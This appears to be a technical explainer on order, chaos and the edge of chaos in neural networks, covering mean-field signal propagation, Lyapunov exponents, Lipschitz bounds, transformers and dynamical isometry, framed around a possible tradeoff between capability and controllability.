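# Near-chaotic dynamics and the controllability of neural networks: is there a tradeoff?

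## How small changes grow or fade inside a neural network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of similar steps. A small change to the input, such as one brighter pixel in a photograph, passes through the same steps and can fade, grow or stay roughly the same size. Physicists call a system ordered if small changes die out and chaotic if they grow. The boundary between the two is called the edge of chaos.

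Many researchers have suspected that systems compute best near that boundary. Matzner's *Neuroevolution on the Edge of Chaos* (2017) lists reports of similar effects in cellular automata (grids of cells that follow simple local rules), in spiking networks and in the circuits of the brain's cortex. If this is true of the networks behind today's AI, computing near the boundary may also have a drawback, because a network that amplifies small changes could be easier to fool and harder to steer.

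### Layers, time steps and tokens

In mathematics a rule that takes one state to the next is a map, and neural networks apply maps over and over.

In a feed-forward network, the steps are layers. The state is a list of activations, the numbers that one layer's units pass to the next. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, shifts the result, and passes every entry through a nonlinear function such as tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, treat the layer index as time so they can use tools from fluid mechanics. The analogy is imperfect because each layer has its own weights and the number of units can differ from layer to layer.

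A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step and takes in new input each time. Its design doesn't limit the number of steps. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple type, the reservoir, in which the recurrent weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the final readout.

Language models add another kind of step. They produce one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, append it to the text so far, and run all their layers again on the longer text. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats generation as a random process whose state is the whole text, so the state gets longer with every step. Small changes also behave differently here because each step ends with the choice of a token. A slight shift in the model's scores usually doesn't change that choice. If it does, the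 texts produced with and without the shift differ by a whole token from then on.

### The Jacobian and its singular values

One small example is enough for most of the definitions. Take the map that doubles the first coordinate of a point in the plane and halves the second:

(x, y) → (2x, y/2)

A change of 0.01 along the first axis grows to 0.02, and the same change along the second axis shrinks to 0.005. A small circle of possible changes becomes an ellipse twice as long as the circle and half as wide.

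The Jacobian of a map is the matrix of its derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one output coordinate changes with one input coordinate, and multiplying a small change in the input by the matrix gives approximately the change in the output. The example is linear, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere, with 2 and 1/2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a network, the Jacobian depends on the input. A tanh unit passes on a small change almost in full when its input is near zero, but almost none of it when its input is large, because the tanh curve is nearly flat there. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of n layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians.

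The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its principal directions. In the example, they are 2 and 1/2. The largest is the maximum factor by which a change can grow in one step.

### Typical growth and worst-case growth

A change in a random direction will usually grow by less than the worst case. Avila and Bochi (2001), in *A formula with some applications to the theory of Lyapunov exponents*, showed for exactly this family of maps that if a map stretches one direction by c and shrinks the other by the same factor, the logarithm of the growth, averaged over all directions, is ln((c + 1/c)/2). For c = 2 that is ln 1.25, so a typical change grows by a factor of 1.25 while the worst one doubles, and changes in about 30% of directions shrink. Averaging the squared growth instead, which is the kind of average behind the gain in the theory of random networks,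 gives 2.125 for the same map.

The gap widens quickly over many steps. Suppose the state turns by a random angle before each step, so the direction stretched by one step rarely lines up with the direction stretched by the next. By a theorem of Dedieu and Shub, which Avila and Bochi prove in a new way, the long-run growth is again a factor of 1.25 per step. After 100 steps, a typical change is about 5 billion times its original size. If the stretching directions lined up every time, the factor would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

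### Lyapunov exponents, infinite and finite

The Lyapunov exponent expresses growth over many steps as a single rate. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance D(0) apart and are D(t) apart after t steps, the exponent is the value that (1/t) ln(D(t)/D(0)) approaches as t goes to infinity. A system has one exponent for each dimension of its state, and the term here means the largest unless stated otherwise. If the example map acts repeatedly with no turning between steps, the exponent is ln 2, about 0.69, because any change with a component in the stretching direction eventually doubles at every step. With random turns, it is ln 1.25, about 0.22.

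The exponent is negative in the ordered phase, positive in the chaotic phase, and zero at the edge of chaos. Matzner measured it in random recurrent networks by shifting a single unit's activation by 10⁻¹² in one of two identical copies of each network. After each time step, the procedure records the distance between the copies and scales the difference back to 10⁻¹². Without this rescaling, the measurement would soon fail because tanh keeps all activations between −1 and 1, which limits how far apart the copies can get.

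That limit is also part of what chaos means. In a chaotic system, states stay within bounds while neighbouring ones separate. The example map has a positive exponent but is not chaotic, because it sends nearly every point to infinity. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the activation functions of ordinary recurrent networks confine every trajectory to a bounded region, inside which nearby trajectories can still diverge rapidly.

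The infinite-time exponent is defined for a limit of infinitely many layers, so it does not strictly apply to a network of 12 or 100. Any fixed number of smooth layers forms a smooth function, so a small enough change in its input always produces a small change in its output. For such a network, one can measure a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which is the logarithm of the largest singular value of the combined Jacobian, divided by the number of layers. Farid puts the depth of language models at between 6 and about 100 layers and concludes that only finite-time notions make sense there. For example, if a change grows by a factor of 1.25 per layer, 12 layers multiply it by less than 15, and a change of one millionth needs about 62 layers to reach size 1. Calling a 12-layer network chaotic means that layers of its kind would amplify small changes without limit if one kept stacking them.

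Growth over a finite number of steps can also differ from growth in the limit. Under the unturned example map, a change that points one degree away from the shrinking axis is still smaller after five steps than it was at the start, although the exponent is positive. In a network, growth depends on the starting input too, so the same network can damp changes at one input and amplify them at another. Storm and colleagues trained small classifiers on points in a plane and found that, in narrow networks, the exponent was large along the border between the two classes, where a slight shift in the input has to change the predicted class. They also warn that the exponent can average zero over all inputs and still be large and positive at some of them.

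### Lipschitz bounds and contraction

The Jacobian describes the effect of small changes around one input. A Lipschitz bound is a number L such that, for any two inputs, however far apart, the outputs differ by at most L times the difference between the inputs. The smallest such L is called the Lipschitz constant, and for the example map it is 2. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) uses this constant to measure worst-case robustness to adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error.

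In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) recall that the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable network equals the largest singular value its Jacobian reaches at any input. Computing the constant exactly is generally intractable, so they calculated a lower bound from the Jacobian at the training examples and an upper bound by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers. In a toy problem with three classes of points in a plane, the bounds were about 136 and 389, and a dense search of the whole input region found 144, close to the lower bound. In ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart.

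The turning map shows one way such a gap arises, since multiplying worst cases assumes that the stretching directions of all layers line up. Khromov and Singh looked for harder inputs by blending the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms, but in a smaller network of the same family the norms less than doubled. They conclude that the measured value is a much better guide than the product of layer bounds. A huge product is therefore poor evidence that a network is fragile, although a small one guarantees that it is robust.

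Contraction is the strictest of these notions. A system contracts if, at every step, the distance between any two states that receive the same input shrinks by at least a fixed proportion. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) expresses this condition as a Lipschitz constant of at most some ρ < 1 for each step. The example map does not contract, even though it shrinks differences in one direction. If its stretching factor were 0.9 instead of 2, it would contract, and after 100 steps any initial difference would be less than 0.003% of its original size. According to *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024), the influence of a contracting system's starting state decays exponentially, and this rules out chaos. A system can be non-chaotic without contracting, because its Lyapunov exponent can be negative even if differences grow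 at some steps, as long as they shrink on average.

### The edge of chaos and the edge of stability

Research on training uses a similar phrase for something else. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves the weights in small steps downhill on the loss, which measures the network's error. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature a, each update with step size η multiplies the signed distance to the bottom by 1 − ηa. If a is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each update overshoots the bottom by more than the last. With a step size of 0.01, this happens when the curvature exceeds 200.

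In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that networks train at this threshold when each update uses the full training set. The largest curvature of the loss climbed to 2/η and then hovered there or just above, while the loss fluctuated in the short term but fell over the long term. Most training uses small random batches of data, and the largest curvature of the full loss then stays below 2/η. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Andreyev and Beneventano found that a curvature computed on the batches settles at 2/η instead.

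The edge of stability and the edge of chaos share some mathematics, since at each a small change neither grows nor fades. At the edge of stability, the change is to the weights and is followed across training updates, while at the edge of chaos it is to the activations and is followed through a network with fixed weights. Halving the step size η doubles the stability threshold 2/η but doesn't affect how a given set of weights transmits a signal. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) calls it suggestive to relate the two and leaves the relation to further research. A finding that networks train at the edge of stability is therefore not evidence that they operate at the edge of chaos.

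### The tradeoff argument

The argument for a tradeoff between capability and control has four premises:

1. Capable networks must be near chaos.
2. Being near chaos makes a network's outputs sensitive to small changes of its input.
3. Sensitivity makes a network's behaviour harder to control.
4. Removing the sensitivity removes the capability.

The first three claims link capability to a loss of control, and the fourth rules out the obvious remedy. Any of them could be false even if the others are true, and the sections below test each in turn.

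Feng, Zhang and Lai (2019) defend a strong form of premise 1 in *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*. They report that image-recognition models perform best near the edge of chaos, and that training pushes models towards it as they become more accurate. This doesn't establish that a good network must be near chaos, or which side of the edge it is on.

Premise 2 can confuse typical growth with worst-case growth, even though it sounds almost true by definition. The edge of chaos describes how small changes grow on average, whereas an attacker looks for the direction in which they grow most. The size of the change also matters. Bauer, Keup and colleagues (2026) present a theory of random recurrent networks in *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks*. In this theory, chaos makes a network's responses jump unpredictably between very similar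 inputs, as one would expect, but the responses vary smoothly over larger differences between inputs.

Premise 3 depends on what "control" means, and the word has several senses.

Premise 4 has a firm mathematical basis. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues, 2019) points out that a contracting system, given a constant input, always settles into the same state, wherever it starts. A network that can rest in any of several states, as a memory does, therefore cannot be contracting everywhere, and neither can one that keeps up a rhythm by itself. Full contraction thus limits what a network can do, but this does not show that a network needs chaos, because a system with several stable resting states can be orderly around each of them.

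## Order, chaos and the boundary between them in random deep networks

"Near chaos" has an exact meaning for very wide networks with random weights, which most networks have when training starts. The individual weights are unpredictable, but each layer adds up so many of them that their combined effect is predictable. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, used this to calculate whether nearby inputs converge or separate, given only the typical size of the weights and biases. Their method is a mean-field theory, meaning it replaces the combined effect of many units with its average.

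### The length of one signal

Take a fully connected network, in which every unit receives the outputs of all N units in the layer before. The total input to unit i is

h_i = Σ_j W_ij φ(h_j) + b_i

where h_j is the total input to unit j one layer earlier, φ is the nonlinearity, W_ij is a weight and b_i is a bias. Each weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σw²/N, and each bias is a draw from one with mean 0 and variance σb². Dividing by N keeps the sum at about the same size however wide the layer is.

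Now hold one layer fixed and look at the next. Each h_i is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal too. Its mean is 0, and its variance is σb² plus σw² times the average of φ(h_j)² over the earlier layer. In a wide layer, that average is almost exactly equal to its expected value. A single number q, the mean of h_i² over a layer, is then enough to follow the length of a signal. It obeys the recursion

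q → σw² E[φ(√q z)²] + σb²

where z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over z.

With a tanh nonlinearity, q settles at a fixed point q*, where the length stays the same from one layer to the next. Poole and colleagues compared the recursion with simulated networks of 1,000 units per layer and found a close match, with q often reaching q* within about four layers. Without biases, q* is zero if σw is below 1, because every layer shrinks the signal. If σw is above 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink, so q* is positive. Random biases keep q* positive for any σw because they add to q at every layer.

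### The correlation of two signals

Send two inputs through the same network. Once both signals have settled at q*, one number describes how they relate: their correlation c, which is 1 for identical signals and 0 for unrelated ones. The same reasoning as before gives

c → (σw² E[φ(u₁) φ(u₂)] + σb²) / q*

where u₁ and u₂ are normal variables with variance q* and correlation c. At c = 1 the two variables coincide and the right-hand side equals 1, so identical inputs stay identical. What matters is the slope of the recursion at that point. If it is below 1, nearly identical inputs become more alike at every layer, and if it is above 1 they become less alike.

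The slope follows from tracking a small difference. Let the two signals differ by δ_j at unit j. The output of that unit then differs by about φ′(h_j) δ_j, where φ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity. The biases are the same for both inputs and cancel. The mean squared difference in the next layer is therefore σw² times the average of φ′(h_j)² δ_j². In a wide random network a small difference is nearly independent of the signal it sits on, so this average splits into a product, and each layer multiplies the squared distance by

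χ1 = σw² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

This gain is also the slope of the correlation recursion at c = 1, because the mean squared difference equals 2q*(1 − c). The Lyapunov exponent is half the logarithm of the gain (*Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, 2026). The factor of one half arises because the gain refers to squared distance.

Even a small departure of the gain from 1 compounds over many layers. A gain of 0.9 multiplies a small distance by √0.9, or about 0.95, at each layer, so 7% of it remains after 50 layers. Over the same depth, a gain of 1 leaves the distance unchanged, and a gain of 1.1 makes it 10.8 times as large. In a tanh network with a bias variance of 0.05, the equations above give these three gains at weight variances of about 1.36, 1.76 and 2.3. The gain describes only typical growth, and the worst case depends on the full set of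 singular values.

### The phase diagram

The edge of chaos is the set of pairs (σw², σb²) for which χ1 = 1. For tanh, these pairs form a curve that starts at σw = 1 when there are no biases. As the bias variance rises, the curve moves to larger weights, because biases push more units into the flat parts of tanh and larger weights are needed to offset the lower slope. The network is in the ordered phase when its weights are smaller than those on the curve, and in the chaotic phase when they are larger.

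Near the start of the curve, the gain is much closer to 1 on the chaotic side than on the ordered side. Without biases, a weight variance of 0.9 gives a gain of 0.9. On the chaotic side, *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives the logarithm of the gain as only about (σw² − 1)²/3. A weight variance of 1.1 therefore gives a gain of about 1.003. Such a network is chaotic by definition, but a small distance grows by less than a tenth over 50 layers.

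In the ordered phase, the correlation between any two inputs approaches 1 with depth, so a deep network gives nearly the same output for everything. In the chaotic phase, the correlation between any two different inputs approaches the same value c*, which is below 1, so two photographs of one dog end up as unlike each other as a photograph of a dog and one of a truck. Both phases erase the information about which inputs were similar. Poole and colleagues also found that networks in the chaotic phase bend a smooth curve of inputs by an amount that grows exponentially with depth, which bears on capability.

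The edge itself preserves only very small differences. For larger ones, Caesar gives the law

1 − c after l layers = ε / (1 + κεl)

where ε is the initial value of 1 − c and κ depends on the nonlinearity and on q*. At the point on the edge with a bias variance of 0.05, κ is about 0.16. A pair that starts with 1 − c = 0.1 is then at about 0.056 after 50 layers. With a gain of 0.9, it would be near 0.0005.

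The ReLU nonlinearity leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half, so χ1 = σw²/2 and the gain is 1 at σw² = 2. *Dropout Universality* (2026) points out that this is also the weight variance in He initialisation, a common starting rule for ReLU networks. The length recursion for ReLU is q → σw²q/2 + σb². At σw² = 2, any bias variance lengthens the signal at every layer, so the edge of chaos is the single point with σw² = 2 and no biases.

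A gain above 1 also means less for ReLU networks. Without biases, doubling every weight multiplies all outputs by the same factor for every input. The distances between signals grow only as fast as the signals themselves, and the class with the highest score stays the same. The correlation between two inputs follows the same recursion whatever the weight variance, and it always rises towards 1. Two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer and about 0.99 after 50. A large gain alone is therefore not evidence that such a network is easy to fool.

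### Chaos in recurrent networks

The threshold at σw = 1 is older than deep learning. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, studied N units that act on one another continuously through random connections. Left alone, the activity of each unit decays, and the inputs from the other units work against the decay:

dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j J_ij φ(h_j)

The connections J_ij have variance g²/N, so g plays the same role as σw in a deep network. (The 1988 paper calls g the gain parameter, but it is not the gain χ1.) In the limit of large N, the theory predicts that activity decays until the network is at rest if g is below a critical value, which is 1 for tanh. Above that value, the activity is chaotic and fluctuates without settling.

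The methods came from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered interactions, according to *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (2024). Sompolinsky and colleagues argued that in chaotic networks, the number of directions in which small changes grow is proportional to N. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) derived the complete set of Lyapunov exponents for large N.

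One theory covers both kinds of network, even though a recurrent network reuses its weights at every step. According to several analyses reviewed in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026), this is because an infinitely wide recurrent network, over a fixed number of steps, passes signals on as if it drew new weights each time.

### Depth scales and gradients

Near the edge, correlations change slowly, and their rate of change limits useful depth. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that the difference between the correlation c and its final value c* shrinks roughly as e^(−l/ξ), where l is the number of layers and ξ is a depth scale. In the ordered phase, ξ = −1/ln χ1, so the depth scale is 9.5 layers when χ1 is 0.9 and about 100 when χ1 is 0.99. In the chaotic phase, the slope of the correlation recursion at c* replaces χ1 in this formula.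 The depth scale grows to infinity as the edge is approached from either phase.

The gain also affects training. Training algorithms adjust each weight using the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight, which they compute from the last layer back to the first. At each layer, this calculation multiplies by the transpose of the same Jacobian that carries small changes forward, so the squared size of the gradient changes by a factor of χ1 per layer, on average. Over 240 layers, a gain of 0.9 shrinks the squared size to about 10⁻¹¹ of its original value, so the early layers hardly learn. A gain of 1.1 makes it about 9 billion times as large, so the updates to those layers are far too big.

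Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in random networks with 240 layers of 300 units, using MNIST images of handwritten digits. The gradients vanished in the ordered phase and exploded in the chaotic phase, at close to the predicted rates. The derivation assumes that the weights in the backward calculation are independent of those in the forward one. They are actually the same weights, but the measurements suggest that the assumption causes little error.

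### How deep a network can be and still learn

In the same paper, Schoenholz and colleagues tested whether the depth scale ξ limits training. They trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers and weight variances from 1 to 4 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Networks could learn if their depth was at most about six times ξ, and those closer to the edge seemed to learn faster. The limit stayed much the same when the researchers changed the dataset, the training time or the training algorithm. They had no explanation for the factor of six, which gives a limit of about 57 layers for a gain of 0.9.

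A further experiment separated two possible causes of training failure, lost correlations and unstable gradients, by using dropout, a training method that switches off random units. With dropout, two copies of one input lose different units and drift apart, so no setting preserves correlations perfectly and ξ stays finite everywhere. The average size of the gradient can still be stable. Switching off 1% of the units limited training to about 100 layers, and ξ predicted this limit well. If only gradient size mattered, very deep networks near the boundary found without dropout would have remained trainable.

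This result partly answers the objection in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) that this literature never defines "signal propagation" and simply equates it with preserving correlations. The depth scale at least predicts something measurable. Caesar has since put the idea in terms of information by estimating how many bits about two inputs' original similarity remain in their similarity at the output.

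How closely a network must start at the edge depends on its depth. Caesar trained tanh networks with 64 units per layer on MNIST for two passes through the data, and averaged over 100 networks for each setting:

| Weight variance at the start | Phase | Accuracy, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, no biases | ordered, gain about 0.33 | 11% | 11% |
| 2, no biases | chaotic, gain about 1.1 | 94% | 57% |
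| set by the mean-field theory | edge of chaos | 95% | 89% |

A network that always guesses the same digit gets 11% accuracy. The networks on the edge of chaos also had an adjusted first layer, which accounts for part of their lead. Even so, a gain of 1.1 barely lowers accuracy at 32 layers but lowers it a great deal at 96.

These experiments concern the start of training and whether the network makes progress from there. The successful networks of Schoenholz and colleagues classified all their training images correctly but only 55% of new CIFAR-10 images, though the study was not designed to improve that figure. A plain network with hundreds of layers needs to start near the edge of chaos, but this doesn't imply that it stays there during training or that the networks nearest the edge become the most capable.

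### Residual connections

Most modern networks are residual networks rather than plain stacks of layers. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to the signal instead of replacing it, so the signal also has a direct path through. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, worked out how this changes the recursions.

In the simplest version, which uses tanh, each layer changes the signal x to x + tanh(h), where h is a random weighted sum of the entries of x. Once the signal is large, most units are in the flat part of tanh and add about 1 or −1. The squared length per unit then grows by about 1 per layer, so after l layers it is about l. Only units whose input is near zero still respond to a small change, and their share falls in proportion to 1/√l. The gain of layer l is therefore 1 plus a constant divided by √l. Multiplying the gains of all layers gives growth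 of the form e^(A√l), where A is a constant. Doubling the logarithm of this growth takes four times the depth, compared with twice the depth in a plain chaotic network.

Once differences are no longer tiny, they grow even more slowly. The squared distance between two distinct inputs eventually grows in proportion to the depth l, and their correlation approaches its final value as a power of l, rather than exponentially as in a plain tanh network. Yang and Schoenholz conclude that residual networks "hover over the edge of chaos" for many layers.

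Not all residual networks show polynomial separation, however. With ReLU, the correlation again changes as a power of depth, but distances and signal lengths grow exponentially, and one simulation overflowed numerically after about 100 layers. A common remedy is to make each layer's contribution smaller in deeper networks. According to *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (2026), multiplying each contribution by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, keeps the output variance bounded, whereas without this factor it grows linearly with depth. With this scaling, the gain of each layer is about 1 + a/L for some constant a, and the product of L such factors is less than e^a at any depth.

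Yang and Schoenholz also trained residual networks on MNIST, and no single measure of distance from the edge predicted the results. With tanh, the best weight variance fell as depth rose, which kept the total growth of the gradient constant. With ReLU, test accuracy was highest where distances and gradients grew most, just short of numerical overflow. How fast correlations converged did not predict accuracy in any experiment. The networks lacked the convolutions and normalisation of practical image classifiers, so the details may not apply to them.

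### Transformers

Language models use the transformer architecture, which alternates two kinds of layers, both with residual connections. Fully connected layers process each token separately, while attention layers give each token a weighted average of information from other tokens. The theory therefore has to describe how similar the tokens within a text become, as well as what happens to a small change.

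In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) found that, for very long text, attention layers change sharply as the random weights that determine how much attention one token pays to another get larger. When these weights are small, each token attends to all others about equally, and repeated averaging makes the tokens identical. When they are large, each token attends to only a few others, favoured by the random weights, and training becomes unstable. Residual connections prevent the first problem but not the second. When the researchers trained 60-layer transformers on short stories, the ones that learned had small attention weights and strong residual connections, so the best setting is well to one side of the transition rather than at it.

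*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) gives the latest results for small changes. Many transformers apply LayerNorm, which rescales each token's list of activations to a standard length, before every attention or fully connected layer. If the squared length per unit is q before rescaling, LayerNorm divides a small change by √q, so a fully connected layer contributes to the gain in proportion to 1/q. Each block (one attention layer and one fully connected layer) adds about the same amount to q. The gain at block b is therefore about 1 + ζ/b, and the product of all the gains grows as b^ζ. The exponent ζ depends on the weight variances but never exceeds 1.

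The formula gives ζ = 2/3 for the standard starting weights of the image transformer in Alekseev's experiments, so the average squared size of a small change grows by a factor of 4 between block 16 and block 128. A plain network with a constant gain of 1.1 per layer would multiply it by about 43,000 over 112 layers. Measurements on a 128-block transformer with real images usually agreed with the theory to within a factor of 1.25 in the middle and later blocks.

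Some recent designs replace LayerNorm with a tanh-like function. Growth then follows the faster e^(A√b) law, as in tanh residual networks. In Alekseev's experiments, with one training run per setting, deeper networks of this design learned more slowly and the deepest failed, while those with LayerNorm learned equally well at every depth tested. The theory assumes that attention is uniform and covers both earlier and later tokens, but in most language models it doesn't cover later ones.

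These results change what we can claim in premise 1 of the tradeoff argument. A plain tanh network is near the boundary only if someone chooses its weights carefully. In a transformer with LayerNorm before each layer, growth follows a power law for any weight variance, so the architecture alone keeps an untrained network close to the boundary, and transformers that become capable start as close to it as those that don't.

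### Narrow networks and trained networks

The recursions are exact only for infinitely wide layers. In a real network, the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared distance fluctuates around χ1, and this lowers the typical result. Caesar illustrates the effect with layers that multiply a quantity by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. A network with equal numbers of each shrinks the quantity by 1% every two layers, but the average over many networks stays at 1 because a few networks have unusually many large factors.

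A typical network at the theoretical edge is therefore slightly ordered. For tanh with 64 units per layer and a bias variance of 0.05, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 14 over 100 layers. Raising the weight variance by about 8/N, where N is the number of units per layer, brings the typical network back to its own edge. This increase is about 0.12 for 64 units and 0.002 for 4,096. *Dropout Universality* also describes corrections that grow with the ratio of depth to width. These corrections are small in the largest models, which are much wider than they are deep.

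Training is a more serious departure from the theory, because the derivation requires weights that are independent of one another and of the input, and training makes them depend on both. The gain computed from σw² and σb² describes the network at initialization and may describe it poorly once training begins.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, compared random and trained transformers. They replaced the weights inside the blocks of trained language models with random ones of various sizes, which gave 156 untrained networks. They passed 96 long documents through each network and measured, at every layer, how clearly a document's tokens differ from those of other documents and in how many directions the tokens vary within a document. The tokens of a document mostly collapsed together when the random weights were small, and the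 documents mostly became indistinguishable noise when the weights were large.

Eight trained models from five families did neither. In a typical one, both quantities reached the same small intermediate region within roughly the first ninth of the layers and stayed there. Deviations from the centre of this region tended to shrink from layer to layer in the trained models, while in the random networks they grew in one direction. Training therefore does much more than shift a random network slightly along the phase diagram. However, these two quantities summarise whole documents, and both could stay steady while the model amplified a change to a single token. Testing for this requires changing the model's inputs or activations and measuring the effect.

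## Dynamical isometry, or passing signals on without stretching them

At the edge of chaos, the gain χ1 is 1, but this is an average over directions, equal to the mean squared singular value of a layer's Jacobian. For example, a layer that stretches one direction by a factor of 1.4 and shrinks another to 0.2 of its length has a gain of 1, because the squares 1.96 and 0.04 average to 1. Dynamical isometry requires all singular values of the whole network's input-output Jacobian to be close to 1, so that a small change to the input keeps roughly the same length whatever its direction.

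### A linear network with Gaussian weights

The simplest test case is a linear network without biases. Its Jacobian is the product of its weight matrices. With independent normal weights of variance σw²/N, the gain is σw², so the edge of chaos is at σw² = 1.

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, worked out all the singular values of such a network in the limit of infinite width. At the edge, the mean squared singular value is 1 at every depth. The largest squared singular value of a network with L layers is

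(L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L

which is close to eL when L is large (e is about 2.718). For one layer the formula gives 4, so a single layer can at most double a change. For 100 layers it gives about 273, so the most stretched direction grows by √273, or about 16.5.

Changes in most other directions shrink almost to nothing. Pennington and colleagues' distribution implies that after 100 layers only about 3% of the singular values are above 1, and half are below 10⁻¹⁵. A change in a random direction still keeps its length, because the few stretched components make up for what the rest lose. Gradients passing back through the network also keep their average size, but they carry almost no information about most directions.

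Even the worst case here grows only with the square root of depth, so the growth rate per layer tends to zero, as it should at the edge of chaos. Multiplying the layers' separate maxima would give 2¹⁰⁰ instead.

### Orthogonal weights

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so all its singular values are 1. The product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. A linear network with random orthogonal weights is therefore perfectly isometric at any depth, even though it has the same gain as the Gaussian network.

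Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) introduced the term dynamical isometry in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. They showed that deep linear networks with orthogonal starting weights need the same number of passes through the data to train at any depth, unlike those with Gaussian starting weights. But linear networks can only compute linear functions, so the important question is how much of this result holds for nonlinear networks.

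### Why tanh networks can come close and ReLU networks cannot

In a nonlinear network, the slopes of the units matter too. Their effect is easiest to follow for hard tanh, a version of tanh made of straight lines, with slope 1 for inputs between −1 and 1 and slope 0 elsewhere. Let p be the share of units on the sloping part. Each layer deletes the other units' entries from the change, a share of 1 − p. To keep the gain at 1, the weights have to stretch everything by 1/√p. With orthogonal weights, Pennington and colleagues found that the largest squared singular value in a deep network at the edge is about

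eL (1 − p)/p

For ReLU, p is one half no matter how small the signals are. An orthogonal ReLU network of 100 layers therefore stretches its worst direction by a factor of about 16.4, almost exactly as much as the Gaussian linear network does. For a ReLU network with Gaussian weights, the factor is about 23.

Hard tanh networks can get closer to isometry. Moving along the edge of chaos towards smaller weights and biases shrinks the signals, which puts more units on the sloping part of the function. At a weight variance of 1.001, p is 99.9%. A network of 100 layers then cannot stretch any change by more than a factor of 1.001⁵⁰, or about 1.05, and it deletes at most a tenth of the directions. The limit on stretching holds at every input, so it is also a Lipschitz bound. However, the network starts out nearly linear, because its signals hardly ever reach the bends in the function.

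The problem with ReLU is that it bends at zero. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018) showed in a second paper, *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, that a ReLU with its corner moved from 0 to −1/2 can come close to isometry, and so can a smoothed ReLU. Small signals stay clear of the moved corner, but signals of any size fall on both sides of a corner at zero. The paper also proves that orthogonal weights are necessary, because any spread in the singular values of the weight matrices grows without limit as layers are added, and the nonlinearity cannot undo it.

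Residual connections provide a way round the result for ReLU. Massucco, Murari and Schönlieb (2025), in *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality*, studied layers of the form

x → x − 2Bᵀ ReLU(Bx + b)

where B is orthogonal. Subtracting the slope of ReLU twice from the direct path leaves 1 or −1. Some directions flip, but none changes length. The researchers trained ReLU networks of 5 to 200 layers on MNIST with six combinations of layer type and starting weights. Only two trained reliably at all depths: this one, and a plain network that reuses one orthogonal matrix in every layer and so preserves changes within a subspace.

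Depth also limits isometry in tanh-like networks. In *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) proved that at the corner of the phase diagram where the weight variance is 1 and there are no biases, the input-output Jacobian shrinks as a power of depth even with orthogonal weights. This rules out isometry in an infinitely deep network. The earlier results are compatible with this because they choose the weight variance to suit a given depth. A network can get close to isometry at any finite depth, but no single setting works for all depths.

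### Isometry and the speed of training

Pennington and colleagues tested in their 2017 paper whether any of this matters for learning. They trained networks of 200 layers with 400 units each on CIFAR-10, averaging over 30 networks per setting and tuning the learning rate for each. All the networks started at the edge of chaos, so they differed only in how far their singular values spread around the same mean:

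| Nonlinearity | Weight variance | Prediction for orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.05 | near isometry, much faster than Gaussian |
| tanh | 2 | little advantage over Gaussian |
| ReLU | 2 | little advantage over Gaussian |

The results matched the predictions. The orthogonal tanh network with small weights learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks, and for that network the choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights mattered more than the choice among four training algorithms. In another test, the number of steps that orthogonal tanh networks needed to reach about 25% accuracy grew only as the square root of depth. Because that accuracy is low, the test measures the speed of early learning rather than final performance.

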